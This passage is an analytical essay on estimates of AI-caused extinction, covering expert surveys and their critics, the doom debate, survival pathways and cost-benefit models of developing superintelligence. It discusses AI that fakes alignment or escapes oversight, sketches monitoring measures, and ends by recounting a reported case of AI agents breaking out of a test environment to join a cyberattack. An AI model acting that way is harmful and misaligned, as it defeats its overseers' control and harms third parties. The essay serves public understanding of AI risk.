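Some individuals give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he thinks the risk from present models is low. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who says about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be misleading because they differ in their time frames and conditions.

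The researchers' 10% includes futures in which people survive without power, so it isn't a 10% chance that everyone dies, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an AI that could wreck the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the scattered survivors. If extinction made up only a tenth of that 10%, its probability would be 1%, and the expected loss would be 80 million of the eight billion people now alive.

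### Are the figures good enough to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate your chance of a car crash from the records of millions of drivers, but nobody has records of other civilizations that built superintelligence. There is also no well-tested theory for calculating the risk, as there is for asteroids. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and nobody can check whether a person is good at judging the chance of an event that has never happened.

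Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, but conceded that "nobody knows how to estimate it", International Business Times reported. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable.

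Critics also complain about the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 question. When another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries, only 3% named existential risk as their main one, according to Portfolio. A member of a team that read thousands of such answers says in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers' concerns are much more immediate. These results don't contradict the 10%, because someone can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method.

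Agreement among estimates can be misleading too. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question. The median answer was 10%, and nine out of ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But developers train these models on much the same human writing, so the answers are far from independent. Human experts' estimates are not fully independent either, because experts read one another's work.

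Narayanan and Kapoor are right that 10% isn't a measurement, but they don't suggest that governments should assume zero, which isn't a measurement either. They recommend policies that would help under a wide range of estimates. Some decisions hardly depend on the figure. If the chance of extinction is only 0.1%, far below what most surveyed researchers said but still much too high to be Pascalian, the expected loss is eight million lives. A $5 billion research program that removed a thousandth of that risk would save 8,000 lives on average, at $625,000 each. Whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% matters much more for a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence, because people would lose whatever good the technology could have done.

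### A warning about poison

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they meant the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as a guarantee. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A doctor with a miracle cure might conceivably save him and leave him only paralyzed, but nobody would mention that before telling him to put the poison down.

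This is a good answer to somebody who thinks that any chance of survival makes a warning false. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether the vial contains poison, which is what most of their critics dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developing advanced AI relies on luck because engineers adjust a vast set of numbers until the system behaves well, rather than programming its goals directly. Nobody can read those numbers to find out what the system would do in new circumstances. Evolution favored humans who ate energy-rich food, and their descendants crave ice cream. Training an AI to be helpful could similarly leave it with strange goals that only happened to produce helpful behavior during training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with such goals would have little use for people and would easily defeat them.

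Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that they haven't shown that disaster is the default outcome. Nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can stop training, test the system and change it. They could also use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones and watch them for signs of plotting. Better laboratory security would make it harder for an AI to escape or start a plague. Years of visible accidents might also alarm governments into acting before a disaster.

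Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that it isn't enough to argue that nobody can align an AI perfectly. People's values also differ, usually without catastrophe, so the question is how closely an AI's values must match human values to avoid one. She notes that AI systems had learned to draw human faces without leaving off the noses, and thinks they might learn human values about as well.

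Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply is that engineers can safely test only systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods that work on those may fail on the first one that is strong enough. Kraus doubts there will be such a sharp break between the two. He may be right, but if he is wrong, nobody will get a second attempt. He doesn't claim the danger is small, and writes that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. He objects to near-certainty, such as Yudkowsky's telling a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI.

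### "Luck could be enough"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2023 that humanity has a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if it handles AI badly. He put the chance above 10% even if the small field working on AI safety stopped growing and had no surprising new insights. Since a takeover is a fairly specific event, he thought "luck could be enough" should be the starting assumption and pessimists had to show otherwise.

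His story has two stages. First, developers would have to make AI of roughly human ability that does what they intend. He thinks danger is likely here but not assured, because nobody knows how training will shape a system's goals. Several imperfect checks might help:

- Developers could train "watchdog" systems to argue that other systems are dangerous.
- They could deliberately try to provoke bad behavior and train the system out of it.
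- They might learn to read a system's internal states and penalize dishonesty.

In the second stage, many trustworthy AI systems would help with research, monitoring and defense before anyone built something much more powerful. Karnofsky compares such measures to a bed net with gaping holes. The holes are a reason to mend the net, but a person who sleeps under it may still avoid malaria.

Karnofsky says he isn't trying to make anybody relax, although this sounds like the good-luck argument. He concludes instead that if the result could easily go either way, many ordinary efforts might tip it, including better security, somewhat better regulation and more careful testing.

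Yudkowsky had written in April 2022 that survival was unattainable, in a post ostensibly meant as an April Fools' joke. He suggested that people should instead try to improve humanity's odds, even if they would almost certainly remain terrible. He and Karnofsky disagree partly about where humanity is on what Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve. If $x$ stands for how well humanity is doing at everything that affects its survival, the chance of survival is

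$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The slope of this curve is $P(1-P)$, so it is steepest when the chance of survival is 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%. Moving a fixed distance along $x$ always multiplies the odds of survival by the same amount, but the chance of survival may rise a lot or hardly at all. Here is what happens if some effort doubles the odds:

| Chance of survival before | After | Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion |
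|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 40 million |
| 10% | 18.2% | 650 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 1.3 billion |
| 90% | 94.7% | 380 million |
| 99% | 99.5% | 40 million |

The same effort is worth over thirty times as much when the chance of survival is 50% as when it is 0.5%. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view therefore has reason to seek a change that would move humanity far along the curve, such as an international ban, while Karnofsky has reason to value dozens of modest improvements. Confident optimists, at the other end of the curve, also have less to gain from modest improvements than Karnofsky does. But even at 0.5%, doubling the chance of survival saves 40 million lives on average, so despair is not a good reason to do nothing.

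People who don't know whether Yudkowsky or Karnofsky is right should mostly act as Karnofsky recommends. If you think the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.5% or 50%, doubling the odds raises it by about 8.6 percentage points on average, and nearly all of that gain comes from the possibility that Karnofsky is right. This assumes that an effort would double the odds in both cases. If Yudkowsky is right about how hard alignment is, most modest efforts may not improve the odds at all, but that would barely lower the average gain.

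### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask anyone who expects humanity to survive to explain how. They describe four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientists never manage to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI has goals that lead it to leave people alive.
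- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that intends to destroy them.

Each faces a difficulty. AI has improved quickly, with enormous investment. A lasting ban would require rivals to give up a race that each wants to win. AI systems might compete with people for resources. Oversight depends on people and switches that sometimes fail, while the systems they must control keep improving.

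Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Let $s_1$ be the chance of a technical plateau, $s_2$ the chance of a cultural plateau if there is no technical one, and so on. The chance of destruction is

$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4).$$

Someone who gives each of the four ways of surviving a 50% chance, provided the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance of destruction at 6.25%. At 10% each, the chance of destruction is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in 10,000. Giving each way between 5% and 25% produces a range of about 32% to 81%. (The paper gives 24% for the lower end, apparently a slip.) Cappelen and colleagues consider 90% for each unreasonably optimistic and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who is 80% sure of one plateau or the other needs to be at least 75% sure of alignment or oversight to keep the risk to 5% or less.

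"Destruction" here includes a drastic fall in population and a loss of people's power to make meaningful choices, and the 5% figure covers a few thousand years. So it isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's 10% for extinction within a decade.

The result also depends on how many ways to survive you list. A fifth with a 50% chance would halve every figure, and the paper allows for adding others. But if one fails, the next may be less likely to succeed. For example, if alignment fails because an AI has learned to fake good behavior, the AI will probably be hard to oversee as well. If the person who gave each way a 50% chance lowers oversight to 10% for this reason, the risk rises from 6.25% to about 11%.

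Cappelen and colleagues mention "incredible good luck" as a further possibility, in which powerful AI systems try to destroy humanity but happen to fail every time. They point out that people would have to be lucky again and again. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an AI's attempt to make a deadly virus would be more likely to fail than succeed. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. People might notice the early failures and stop later attempts, but then they would be relying on oversight as well as luck.

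### The case for going ahead

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, has called the present course "playing Russian roulette with humanity". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom rejects that comparison. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like having a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill you, because everyone now alive will die of something, and superintelligence might cure aging.

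His simplest calculation counts only people who are already alive. On average they have about 40 years left. If they kept the death rate of a healthy young adult, they would live for about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability $p$ of killing everyone then raises average life expectancy as long as

$$(1-p) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $p$ below about 97%.

That compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait until it is safer. Bostrom's further models therefore include progress in safety research. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. In a rough version of these models, if the risk is 20% today and research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%. That is a relative gain of 2.5% for the people who live to see it, which easily outweighs the loss to the 0.75% who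 die. After about ten years, the risk is 7% and the gain from waiting another year no longer exceeds the loss from that year's deaths, so launching then is best. If research cut the risk by only a hundredth each year, waiting would not be worthwhile. In many of Bostrom's own models, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only ten years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 20%. As Bostrom acknowledges, the calculation also leaves out future people, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct but almost nothing from a delay. In a 2003 paper that did count them, he argued that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth waiting more than ten million years. Among people now alive, a 90-year-old has far more reason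 to hurry than a child. A handful of companies would also be deciding for everybody, whereas a surgical patient agrees to his own operation. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

The economist Charles Jones considers wealth instead of long life in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use it for $T$ years and then stop, keeping its gains. Starting from a consumption of 1, it chooses $T$ to maximize

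$$e^{-0.01T}\, u\!\left(e^{0.10T}\right),$$

the chance of surviving multiplied by the utility of what survivors consume. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so this ratio rises. Society should stop when it reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

How soon that happens depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. At 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

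| $\gamma$ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

A modest difference in assumptions about the value of money can change the risk of extinction that society should accept from one in three to one in fifty. Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lengthens lives, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. This brings his conclusion closer to Bostrom's.

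The values for growth and risk are assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the stopping ratio would be 5, which is below today's 6, and society shouldn't use the technology at all, whatever $\gamma$ is. The model also assumes that everyone can stop together and that the danger ends when they do. Neither is likely if several countries have the technology or if an AI has already escaped.

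Jones also takes the risk seriously. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he starts from the value that American agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of the country's output per head. He concludes that spending at least 1% of national income each year on reducing the risk could be justified even if we give no weight to future generations, provided the spending works.

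### Restrictions at OpenAI in August 2026

Companies sometimes have to decide how to handle a system before anyone knows how dangerous it is. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts that in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a closed environment during a security test and joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's safety rules. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls.

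OpenAI paused before it knew whether Astra had reached the critical level. Because the pause was easy to reverse, it required much less evidence than a permanent ban would have. On September 1, the company decided that Astra was at the critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with limits on its use for hacking. It had accepted some risk after taking steps to reduce it, though it also judged for itself whether those steps were enough. Too much caution in August would have lost the company some weeks of work, while too little would have harmed mainly the owners of the computers that Astra broke into.
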